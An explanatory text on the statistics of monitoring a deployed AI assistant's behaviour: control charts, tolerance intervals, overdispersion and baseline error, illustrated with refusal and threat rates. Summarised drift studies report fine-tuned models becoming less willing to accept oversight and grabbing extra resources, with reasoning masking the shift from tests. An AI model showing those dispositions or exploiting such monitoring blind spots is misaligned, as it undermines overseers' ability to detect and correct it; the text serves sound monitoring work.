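The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations gives a range of −4,800 to 14,800, while the range that leaves 2.5% of gaps on each side is about 130 to 18,400. Because a gap can't be negative, the company using the first range would never get an alarm for gaps that are too short, even if the assistant misused its tools in every conversation. Both the prediction and tolerance formulas have this weakness when readings are skewed.

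One remedy is to take the smallest and largest baseline readings as the limits. The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 that these form a tolerance interval for any continuous distribution. Sort the m baseline readings in order. They divide the number line into m + 1 segments, and if nothing has changed, a new reading is equally likely to land in any of them. It falls below the smallest or above the largest with a probability of 2/(m + 1), which is 6.9% for 28 readings. The confidence that the range holds at least a share q of all future readings is:

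1 − mqᵐ⁻¹ + (m − 1)qᵐ

With 28 readings, the company can be only 41% confident that the range from the smallest to the largest holds at least 95% of future readings (q = 95%). It can be 95% confident that the range holds at least 84% of them, and would need 93 baseline readings to have the same confidence for 95%. For the gaps between tool calls, the smallest of 28 is about 180 on average and the largest about 19,600, so the method handles the skew well. However, one freak reading can set a limit, so it is especially important to check the baseline in Phase I.

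The bootstrap uses the baseline data as a stand-in for the unknown distribution. Suppose the company wants a range for the daily mean of a skewed score, such as tool calls per conversation. It draws 500 of the 14,000 baseline scores at random, allowing repeats, and computes their mean. After 10,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means form an approximate 95% prediction interval. For refusals, the same method gives 12 to 29 a day, or 2.4% to 5.8%, which is close to the formula's result. If the company drew 14,000 scores each time instead of 500, it would get a confidence interval for the mean, which is too narrow to use as an alarm limit.

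Garcia-Lorite and Merino bootstrapped 300 answers to their question about the best music album, drawing 1,000 samples at each of several sizes and measuring each sample's total variation distance from the full set. The range containing the middle 95% of these distances narrowed as the samples grew. At any sample size, it was wider for a version of the prompt that produced eleven different albums than for one that produced two. They conclude that no single sample size suits every task.

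Percentiles can also set a limit for a count. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting whether a provider has substituted another model, counts the atypical responses in an audit. To set the alarm limit, the auditor runs the genuine model under several configurations, simulates many audits for each, and records the 95th percentile of each configuration's counts. The limit is the largest of these percentiles. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for every configuration the auditor tried, but the rate may be higher if an honest provider uses a different one.

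### Ranking new data against the baseline

Ranks can be used to calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. In *Statistical process control via p-values*, Nguyen and Wang (2026) use a statistical test to compare each new sample with a Phase I baseline, and raise an alarm when the p-value is at or below a threshold α.

The Mann–Whitney test is one suitable choice. To monitor answer length, the company could rank today's 500 lengths together with the 14,000 from the baseline. If nothing has changed, today's ranks are a random selection from 1 to 14,500, whatever the distribution of lengths. The test compares every new answer with every old one and calculates how often the new one is longer. The expected share is 50% if nothing has changed, and a share far from that gives a small p-value. A few extremely long answers have little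 influence because the test uses only their ranks. However, the p-value is too small if the conversations are not independent.

If the company ranks whole days instead, it has only 28 baseline readings. A new reading can then take only 29 places in the ranking, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/29, or 3.4%. For a false alarm rate of 0.27%, the company would need about 370 days of baseline.

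Nguyen and Wang tried the Mann–Whitney test on data from the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. They monitored three variables, shifted two of them in opposite directions, and tested which had shifted and in which direction. With a baseline of 50 observations and a threshold of 5%, at least one of these conclusions was wrong in no more than 3.2% of simulated samples. They also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on normal data at a threshold of 1%. It detected a shift of one standard deviation almost immediately but took an average of 374 samples to detect a doubling of the variance. A rank-based method can therefore have a sound false alarm rate but be slow to detect some kinds of change.

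If each p-value has at most a probability α of causing a false alarm, the probability of a false alarm within the first t readings is at most tα, no matter how the readings depend on each other. From this, Nguyen and Wang derive an average run length of at least (1 + 1/α)/2, which for α = 0.27% is 186 readings, about half the usual 370. The higher figure of 1/α requires each p-value to be valid whatever the earlier data were. Reusing one baseline can break this condition, because an unusually low baseline makes every later day look high. The bound of (1 + 1/α)/2 is often very cautious. In simulations with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a baseline of 50 observations and α = 1%, the bound was 50.5 readings and the average run length was about 1,470.

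Random ordering can also help the company check the baseline itself. Wu (2025), in *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns*, gives each reading a 1 if it is at or above a threshold and a 0 otherwise. If the process is stable, every order of the ones and zeros is equally likely. If 14 of the company's 28 days count as high, those days form 7.5 unbroken runs on average, and four or fewer runs occur only about 1% of the time. If the refusal rate had risen gradually during the month, the high days would be bunched near the end and form very few runs.

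### The ordinary range of a distance

A distance between two distributions has no sign, so it needs only an upper limit. The company can estimate this limit by repeatedly splitting its baseline data:

1. Draw 500 of the 14,000 conversations at random and set them aside as an imitation of a new day.
2. Compute the distance between these 500 and the remaining 13,500.
3. Put them back and repeat, for example 10,000 times.
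4. Take the 95th percentile of the distances, or a higher one for fewer false alarms.

With baseline shares of 90% full answers, 6% partial answers and 4% refusals, the 95th percentile of the total variation distance is about 0.028. A false alarm rate of 0.27% requires a higher limit of about 0.041. The earlier example, in which partial answers doubled and the distance was 0.06, would raise an alarm under either limit.

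The groups need to be the same size as in real use. If the company split its baseline into two halves of 7,000, the 95th percentile would be only 0.010, and about 60% of ordinary days would exceed it. This repeats the confidence interval mistake, because the company would be applying a limit based on the variation of large samples to a small one. Random splitting also mixes conversations from different days. If days differ, the company should set aside one whole day at a time and compare it with the other 27, which preserves those differences but yields only 28 distances.

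Several published methods pool the old and new outputs before splitting them, as in the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies this to the average log probabilities of single tokens, requested many times from each of two services. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies it to a distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Pooling gives a valid p-value for each comparison, but the team has to repeat the procedure with every new batch. Splitting only the baseline gives a limit the team can set in advance and plot on a chart.

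*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* collects two independent samples from the same unchanged model. Because the model has not changed, any difference between them shows how much of a later shift could be noise. The probe set contains six paraphrases of most questions, and answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. Resampling single answers would therefore make the ordinary range look too narrow, so the analysis resamples whole questions. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) also measures the false alarm rate directly by running its test on unchanged models 24 times, with 4,000 samples each time.

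### A behaviour the baseline never contained

Suppose the grader also checks for threats against users and has found none in the 14,000 baseline conversations. All 28 readings are zero, so their standard deviation is zero, and the prediction and tolerance formulas both give a range from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap can only redraw zeros. The smallest and largest readings are also zero, but Wilks's reasoning still lets us say with 95% confidence that about 90% or more of future days will also have a reading of zero.

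The exact confidence interval is more informative. Its upper end is 0.026%, or about one conversation in 3,800. If the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day, a record with no threats is compatible with up to thirteen threats a day in live traffic.

The company can also calculate how surprising a first threat would be. If nothing has changed, a single threat among all 14,500 conversations is equally likely to be in any of them, so the probability that it is in one of today's 500 is 500/14,500, or 3.4%. This is 1/29, the same as the probability that today's reading is the highest of 29 days. If there were two threats in total, the probability that both occurred today would be 0.12%. At a false alarm rate of 0.27%, two such threats would therefore trigger an alarm, but one would not. For behaviour this serious, the company should investigate the first case anyway, because missing a real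 problem is much worse than reading one conversation unnecessarily.

Some distances are more sensitive to new behaviour than others. If 5 of today's 500 conversations contain threats, this adds only 0.01 to the total variation distance, well below the limit of 0.028. It adds 0.005 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, more than the 95% limit of about 0.002 that the same splitting procedure gives. A simple count of threats is far more sensitive than either distance, because five threats today after none in the baseline would happen by chance about once in twenty million times.

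All of these calculations depend on the grader having a category for the behaviour. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino collected 300 answers to one of their album prompts instead of 50, the number of different albums rose from seven to eleven, so the smaller sample had missed answers even to a simple question. If the company's grader can choose only between full answers, partial answers and refusals, it will probably label a threatening reply as a full answer, and neither the count nor the distances will change. The grader needs an "other" category from the start, and someone has to read the replies in it.

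## Why an unchanged model gives different readings

The company's 95% prediction interval of 2.3% to 5.7% assumes that every conversation independently has a 4% chance of a refusal. With 500 conversations a day, readings would have a standard deviation of 0.88 percentage points. Real readings usually vary more, even when the model is unchanged. Grading more conversations a day reduces some of the variation, but the rest shrinks only with more days of readings. A company that confuses these two kinds of variation can spend a lot on grading and still get too many false alarms.

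### Random tokens and rounding errors

The software draws each token at random, so the same request can get a refusal in one conversation and a full answer in the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes this random draw.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini scored 0.24 and a small Llama model run locally scored 0.09. A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.03 to 0.05, which is one distinct answer divided by 30 or 20 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, both models gave a new answer almost every time. The study counts any difference in wording as a distinct answer and leaves out runs that ended in a refusal, so it can't show how much a refusal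 rate would vary.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences at temperature zero to rounding. Many services run their models with 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits. In one common format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a processor adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adds 1, it rounds the result up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds the result down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. The order of such additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which names changing server load, because it changes the batch size, as the main reason hosted models give varying answers.

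As with border inputs, rounding can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model preferred "know" to "have" by 49.8% to 43.9% in one run, while in another "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. The researchers ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups. On larger sets of problems, the standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 2 points. With 32-bit numbers, they fell to less than half a point.

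Rounding errors largely average out over many prompts, and they matter most for a small probe set at temperature zero. In live traffic at ordinary temperatures, random token sampling varies the answers far more, so rounding should add very little to the variation in a refusal rate.

### Which prompts, and which answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over n prompts into two parts:

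Var(average) = (variance between prompts + variance between answers to the same prompt) / n

In the earlier probe set of 1,000 prompts, the assistant always refuses 20 and refuses 40 half the time. The refusal probability has a variance of 0.0284 across prompts, and repeated answers to the same prompt have an average variance of 0.0100. These add up to 0.0384, which is 0.04 × 0.96, the variance of a single refuse-or-answer outcome when the overall refusal rate is 4%.

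The choice of prompts and the variation between answers both contribute to the standard deviation of 0.62 points for newly drawn prompts, but only the variation between answers contributes to the 0.32 points for a fixed list. Sending each prompt on the list four times would halve the 0.32 points to 0.16. Repeats don't reduce the variation from the choice of prompts, though. No matter how many times the company repeated the list, the result would still have a standard deviation of more than 0.53 points as an estimate of the refusal rate for all requests of this kind.

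In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the noise from the randomness of models' answers and from the choice of questions for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually produced more noise than the choice of questions did. Averaging over repeated answers can therefore make smaller differences detectable. On a set of 164 programming problems, an analyst who treats the two models' results as separate samples needs a difference of about 11 points for statistical significance. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

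Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make readings steadier, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. At temperature zero, an assistant that normally refuses a prompt 45% of the time might never refuse it. If the normal refusal rate then fell to 20%, a probe run at temperature zero would show no change.

### Comparing a model with itself

Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls its comparison of two samples from an unchanged model a null test. The study uses two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot.

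Two of its three probe sets contain 30 questions each, which Kaplan calls stems, with six paraphrases per stem. One tests self-interest, meaning whether the model declines options that would give it more resources or access than its task needs. The other tests whether the model lets its operator stop or modify it. The third set contains 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. The main indicator is the share of answers that a classifier labels as aligned, such as those that decline the extra resources.

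Kaplan tested 40 combinations of model, training and settings, and each answered every probe twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 combinations, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero once for acceptance of oversight and never for harmful requests.

Kaplan used the same data to calculate the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose rates were closer to 50%, where yes-or-no answers vary most. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

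A null test covers only the sources of variation that differ between its two samples. If a company runs its probes twice in one afternoon, it learns how much the answers vary within that afternoon, but not how much they vary between days. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on another server instance, its self-interest rate was 2.8 points lower, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.6. The gap almost disappeared when he excluded answers that took no position, so the server may not have been the cause. Still, a team should spread its null tests over the same range of days and servers as its later readings.

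### The same weights with reasoning on and off

A model's reasoning setting can change its readings far more than chance does. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest.

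| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When the harmful share is 75%, a test with reasoning on shows no change, while the same weights without reasoning are 30 points less aligned. Very little reasoning hides most of the change. In a separate run at the same share, alignment dropped by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Measurements of the model's internal state also changed steadily as the harmful share grew.

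One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so the training mainly affected answers the model gives directly. Reasoning also pushes every copy towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, but this can't account for 30 points. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the change, though that result is less certain.

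The reasoning result comes from one small model, with only one training run for most of the harmful shares, and Kaplan caused the change deliberately. It may not hold for larger models or for a provider's ordinary updates. A baseline applies only to the reasoning setting used to measure it. If the provider shortens the reasoning to save money, readings may jump even though the weights are the same. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, so the company would need two baselines for its probe set.

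### How much the grader adds

To see how much noise the classifier contributed, Kaplan had it label 600 replies a second time. It gave the same label in 98.5% of cases. In the self-interest comparisons, its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Even where the classifier's share was 16%, a perfectly consistent classifier would reduce the standard error by only 8%, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier.

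Messing (2026) appears to find the opposite in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three language models graded 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders, including how they reacted to particular responses and to the wording of their instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. In this and another application, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

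Messing's figure includes how much the result would change with a different grader. Kaplan's does not, because Kaplan used one classifier throughout, so its strictness affected both sides of each comparison. If the company publishes that its assistant refuses 4% of requests, it needs the larger margin of error, because another grader might have found 3% or 6%. It can use the smaller margin to compare this month's refusal rate with last month's, provided the grader has not changed.

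More data cannot correct a grader's general strictness. Messing calculated 95% intervals for pairwise comparisons of chatbots, using one grader with one set of instructions, and checked how often the intervals contained the average over three graders and five sets of instructions. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but dropped to 78% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around that one grader's verdict.

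When the same grader rates both the old and the new outputs, its constant errors cancel only partly for a proportion, although Kaplan argues that they cancel. Suppose the company's grader misses 10% of refusals and wrongly labels 1% of other conversations as refusals. The company then records a true rate of 4% as 4.56% and a true rate of 5.5% as 5.90%, so it measures a real increase of 1.5 points as only 1.34. If the errors are independent, the variance formula needs no extra term, because each label is still a yes or a no, and the company can use the rate it records.

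### Conversations that resemble each other

Successive replies in one conversation tend to agree, as do answers to paraphrases of one question. Such items form a cluster, and each additional one adds less information than an independent item would.

Miller gives a standard error that allows for this:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the usual standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster. If the scores of both items in a pair tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If items in a cluster are no more alike than any others, the products cancel out and the usual formula is correct.

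Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the usual one on a set of mathematics questions, each translated into ten languages. It was three times the usual one on a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times on another reading test. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the size of the correction from the data.

For clusters of equal size g, a common shortcut is to multiply the variance by 1 + (g − 1)r, where r is the correlation between two items in the same cluster. Suppose the company graded five replies from each of its 500 conversations, or 2,500 in total. If r were 0.5, the variance would be three times as large as for independent replies, so they would carry as much information as 833 independent ones. In Kaplan's study, the similarity of paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, so 180 answers could carry as little information as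 60 independent ones.

The company avoids one layer of clustering by counting whole conversations, but several of those conversations may come from the same customer. Suppose one business sends 2% of the traffic, all from a single template. On one day in five, the template contains a phrase that makes the assistant refuse every request, and on other days the assistant refuses none. This customer alone gives the overall daily refusal rate a standard deviation of 0.02 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.8 percentage points. Grading more conversations from the same day would not remove this variation.

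### Days that differ

For the average of m daily readings with n independent conversations each, the components add up approximately as follows:

Var(average) = (V_prompts + V_answers + V_grader) / (nm) + V_days / m

For a yes-or-no label, the three terms in brackets sum to p(1 − p). V_days, the variance of the true daily rate, is not divided by n, so only averaging over more days reduces its effect, and a single reading (m = 1) includes all of it.

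| Source of variation | More conversations a day | More days |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens and rounding | helps | helps |
| Which requests the sample contains | helps | helps |
| Random slips by the grader | helps | helps |
| Changes in the true daily rate | no effect | helps |
| Weekly cycle | no effect | helps, in whole weeks |
| Slow wandering | no effect | helps slowly |
| Strictness of the chosen grader | no effect | no effect |

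Suppose the company's true daily rate varies around 4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation of a reading is then √(0.88² + 0.8²) = 1.19 points instead of 0.88. This extra variation is called overdispersion. The company can no longer derive the standard deviation from the refusal rate, so it has to estimate it from its 28 readings. To allow for the uncertainty in that estimate, it replaces the factor 1.96 in the prediction interval with 2.05, from Student's t distribution. The 95% interval widens from 2.3–5.7% to about 1.5–6.5%.

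If the company instead sets three-standard-deviation limits that account only for random sampling, the limits are 1.4% and 6.6%. If readings are normally distributed, it should then expect a false alarm about every 37 days instead of every 370. Larger samples make false alarms more frequent, because the limits move closer together while the true daily rate varies as much as before.

| Conversations graded a day | Standard deviation from sampling alone | Actual standard deviation | False alarms with limits from sampling alone |
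|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.88 points | 1.19 points | one in 37 days |
| 1,000 | 0.62 points | 1.01 points | one in 15 days |
| 5,000 | 0.28 points | 0.85 points | one in 3 days |
| 50,000 | 0.09 points | 0.80 points | three in 4 days |

The company can check for overdispersion by comparing the variance of its 28 readings with the variance expected from sampling. In this example the variances are 1.41 and 0.77, a ratio of 1.8. If every day had the same true rate, a ratio this high would occur about once in 200 baseline windows. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of 0.64, or 0.8 squared, for V_days.

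The standard repair for a control chart of proportions is the p′ (p-prime) chart, which the statistician David Laney proposed in 2002. It has three steps:

1. Express each reading as a number of sampling standard deviations above or below the average rate.
2. Estimate the standard deviation of these numbers from the differences between successive days. It is about 1 if sampling explains all the variation, and 1.35 in the company's case.
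3. Multiply the distance from the average to each control limit by that factor.

The company's limits move to about 0.4% and 7.6%, which restores the average of 370 days between false alarms but slows detection. If the true rate rose to an average of 5.5%, an alarm would take about 18 days with the wider limits, compared with seven or eight days for a company whose readings varied only through sampling.

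Laney's method adjusts all the variation for sample size, although the daily component doesn't depend on it. On a Sunday with only 300 conversations, it gives a standard deviation of 1.53 points, whereas adding the components gives 1.39. The difference matters little unless sample sizes vary a lot.

### Weekly cycles and slow wandering

Some of the variation between days is predictable. Suppose the assistant refuses 4.4% of conversations on weekdays, when business customers are active, and 3.0% at weekends. The average is still 4.0%. This pattern gives the daily rate a standard deviation of 0.63 points, which accounts for most of the 0.8-point variation between days. If the company compares each reading with the average for that kind of day, the standard deviation of its readings falls from 1.19 to 1.00 points. A reading of 5.5% then looks much more unusual on a Sunday than on a Wednesday.

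That cycle comes from the users, but Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for cycles in a model that received the same input every time. From August to October 2025, they sent one physics question to a dated version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. They report daily and weekly cycles that account for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages. They suggest that the cycles arise because providers save computing power at busy times, but they did not test this.

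The published figures give reasons to doubt the cycles. The researchers tested nearly 90 frequencies, each against a threshold that pure noise exceeds 5% of the time, so about four peaks should appear even if there are no cycles. They found six. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard deviation for averages of ten independent scores should be 0.082. The reported strength of the peaks implies that it was about 0.083, so random variation between answers can explain almost all of the variation in the averages. The data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

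The same study found no significant trend over the three months. Its test used Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between readings close together in time. With the usual standard errors, a few good days in a row could look like a trend.

This correlation between successive readings is called autocorrelation. It arises when the refusal rate changes slowly, for instance because a news story prompts people to ask the assistant medical questions for a week. If yesterday's reading was high, today's will probably be high too, so the company learns less from it about the long-run average than it would from an independent reading.

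Suppose the correlation between readings one day apart is ρ, between readings two days apart ρ², and so on. Adding up the correlations of one reading with all the others, before and after it, multiplies the variance of the average by roughly:

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3. The effective number of readings is the actual number divided by this factor, so 28 readings tell the company as much about the average as about 9 independent ones. (The sum is slightly smaller for a window of only 28 days, and the exact figure is 9.8.)

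The effect is weaker in the company's case, because only the true daily rate is correlated from one day to the next. The 500 conversations are a new random sample each day, which weakens the correlation between readings. If the true rates have a day-to-day correlation of 0.5, the readings have a correlation of only 0.23, and the 28 readings give about as much information as 15 independent ones.

Autocorrelation can also make Laney's correction underestimate the variation, because it relies on differences between successive days, which are small when the rate drifts slowly. If successive readings had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would be about 29% too low, and false alarms would occur about once a month. They would also cluster, since a high day tends to follow another high day. The correlation is difficult to measure from a short baseline. With 28 independent readings, the estimated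 correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a value of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

When the true daily rate wanders slowly, grading more conversations does little to reduce the variation in the average. With a correlation of 0.5 between the true daily rates, the company's 28-day average has a standard deviation of 0.30 points. Grading all 50,000 conversations every day, a hundred times as many as now, would reduce this to 0.26. Extending the window to 56 days at 500 conversations a day would reduce it to 0.22.

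## How errors in the baseline change the false alarm rate

The figure of one false alarm in 370 days assumes that the company knows the true mean and standard deviation of its readings. It has only estimates from 28 days, and another 28 days would have given different estimates. The control limits therefore contain a random error, and the same error affects every later comparison.

The calculations below continue the example with overdispersed readings, which have a mean of 4.0% and a true standard deviation of 1.19 percentage points. They assume that the readings are independent and normally distributed. If the company knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, its three-standard-deviation limits would be 0.4% and 7.6%.

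### The run length of one particular baseline

The conditional average run length is the mean number of readings until a false alarm, given the limits that one particular baseline produced. Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht, in *Effects of Standard Deviation Estimation on The X̅ Control Chart*, give an exact formula for the case where only the standard deviation is estimated. They derived it for charts of averages, but it also holds for single readings:

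conditional false alarm rate = 2Φ(−3s/σ)

Here s is the estimated standard deviation, σ is the true one, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The conditional average run length is one divided by the false alarm rate. If s is 10% too low, the limits lie 2.7 true standard deviations from the mean, so the false alarm rate is 0.69% and the average run length is 144 days.

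| Estimated standard deviation | Control limits | Average run length | 28-day baselines with an estimate this low or lower | 100-day baselines with an estimate this low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 1.1% to 6.9% | 61 days | 8% | 0.2% |
| 10% too low | 0.8% to 7.2% | 144 days | 26% | 8% |
| Correct | 0.4% to 7.6% | 370 days | 54% | 52% |
| 10% too high | 0.1% to 7.9% | 1,034 days | 79% | 92% |

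About one 28-day baseline in four therefore underestimates the standard deviation by 10% or more, compared with about one 100-day baseline in twelve. The company can't tell which row of the table applies to its baseline, because it doesn't know the true standard deviation.

The problem is this large only because the readings are overdispersed, so the standard deviation has to be estimated from the daily values instead of calculated from the refusal rate. An estimate from 28 daily values has a typical error of about 14%, compared with about 2% for the calculation.

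On this kind of chart, an error in the estimated mean affects the false alarm rate less than an error in the estimated standard deviation. If the estimated mean is wrong by one standard error (0.22 points), the average run length drops from 370 to 314 days. If the estimated standard deviation is one standard error too low, it drops to about 105 days. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports the same difference in simulation studies.

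### Why the average over all baselines misleads

Much of the older literature evaluated a chart by its average run length over all the baselines a user might have drawn. If only the error in the standard deviation is counted, this average is about 1,160 days for the company, three times the 370 it wanted. But half of all baselines give a run length under 328 days, and one in ten gives one under 71. The average is high because a few baselines greatly overestimate the standard deviation and produce run lengths of thousands of days.

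The false alarm rate, averaged over the same baselines, is almost 0.6%, more than twice the intended 0.27%. The average run length is still longer than planned because each baseline's run length is 1/p, where p is its false alarm rate, and the average of 1/p does not equal one divided by the average of p.

Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X̅ and X Shewhart Control Charts*, found this effect by simulation. Textbooks at the time recommended estimating the limits from 20 to 30 subgroups of five measurements. With 30 subgroups, each new point had a 0.378% chance of a false alarm, or one in 265, but the simulated average run length was 403. The standard deviation of the run lengths was 563, but it would have been almost equal to the mean if false alarms had been independent. It was larger because many runs were short and a few were extremely long.

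False alarms on different days are not independent, because every reading is compared with the same limits. In the company's case, the chance of a false alarm on any given day, as calculated before monitoring starts, is about 0.6%. After one false alarm, the chance for each later day rises to about 1.7%, because the alarm makes it more likely that the limits are too narrow. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first thirty days is about 14%, compared with 8% if the limits were exactly right.

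Adjusting the limits until the average run before a false alarm, taken over all baselines, is 370 makes early false alarms more common. Long runs raise the average, so the limits have to be narrowed to bring it back to 370. Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S2 control chart false alarm behavior*, gives an example from a chart that detects increases in variability. With limits adjusted in this way, the chart took an average of 22.6 readings to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation when the true variance was known, but only 13.1 when the baseline consisted of ten samples. Detection appears faster with less data because the limits are narrower.

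Bischak and Trietsch (2007), in *The rate of false signals in X-bar control charts with estimated limits*, call the average run length a confusing concept for these charts and prefer to study the rate of false signals. For a team with one baseline, the relevant quantity is the false-signal rate of its own limits.

### How much data unadjusted limits need

Many published results on control charts don't apply directly to charts with estimated limits. *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* (Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues, 2006) points out that many studies of Phase II assume known parameters, although estimating them changes how a chart performs. Estimates of how much data would make this effect negligible vary widely, mainly because researchers use different criteria.

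Quesenberry studied how many baseline readings a chart needs to behave, on average, much as it would with known limits. For charts of single readings, with the standard deviation estimated from the differences between successive readings, the average run length was 1,106 with 50 baseline readings and 428 with 300. Quesenberry recommended at least 300, but noted that the chart's behaviour came close to that with known limits only at about 2,000.

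In *The Difficulty in Designing Shewhart X-bar and X Control Charts with Estimated Parameters* (2015), Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues objected that this criterion averages over the differences between users. Two companies with identical assistants but different baseline months could have very different false alarm rates. They therefore measured how much the conditional average run length varies between baselines, and concluded that no realistic amount of Phase I data gives confidence that a baseline's run length will be close to the intended value.

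Jardim and colleagues require a 90% probability that the false alarm rate is no more than a tenth above 0.27%. The last row of the table shows the result of their formula for this criterion.

| Source | What the chart plots | What counts as enough | Baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quesenberry | Single readings | Average behaviour close to that with known limits | At least 300 readings |
| Quesenberry | Averages of five measurements | Average behaviour close to that with known limits | About 100 subgroups |
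| Saleh and colleagues | Averages of five measurements | Little variation in average run length between baselines | 1,200 subgroups |
| Jardim and colleagues | Averages of five measurements, with a known mean | 90% chance of a false alarm rate of 0.297% or less | About 2,200 subgroups |

For single daily readings, the criterion in the last row would require about 8,650 of them, or nearly 24 years.

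*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) finds no support for a universal minimum amount of baseline data. The amount needed depends on the chart, the estimator, the criterion and whether the user corrects the limits. Jiang and Yang ask anyone who claims a guarantee to state whether it applies to one baseline, to the average over baselines, or to a given percentage of them. They also describe a correction by Albers and Kallenberg that reduced the requirement in one setting with normally distributed data from about 300 observations to about 40. These figures don't transfer to other charts, but they show that correcting the limits can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

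### Widening the limits to guarantee a run length

Albers and Kallenberg's exceedance probability criterion requires the conditional average run length to reach a specified value with high probability, such as 90%. At 90%, at most one baseline in ten gives limits that are too narrow.

For a chart of single readings, Does and colleagues note, this amounts to a tolerance interval. The company wants to be 90% confident that its limits contain at least 99.73% of ordinary readings. In the earlier tolerance formula it therefore replaces 1.96 with 3 and uses the 10th percentile of the chi-squared distribution, which is 18.11 for 28 readings:

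k = 3 √(27 × (1 + 1/28) / 18.11) = 3.73

If the estimated standard deviation is 1.19 points, the upper limit rises from 7.6% to 8.4%. The lower limit falls below zero, so the chart can no longer detect a drop in refusals.

Most charts have no such formula. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, developed a method that works for many types. It treats the estimated baseline as if it were the truth, simulates new baselines from it, and measures how much damage the estimation errors do. For the company, the steps are:

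1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the 28 readings, 4.0% and 1.19 points.
2. Draw 28 artificial readings from a normal distribution with these values, and compute their mean and standard deviation.
3. Find the multiplier that limits based on the artificial estimates would need for an average run length of 370, if future readings came from the distribution in step 2. If the artificial standard deviation were 10% too low and the mean correct, the multiplier would be 3/0.9, or 3.33.
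4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times.
5. Use the multiplier that is large enough for 90% of the artificial baselines.

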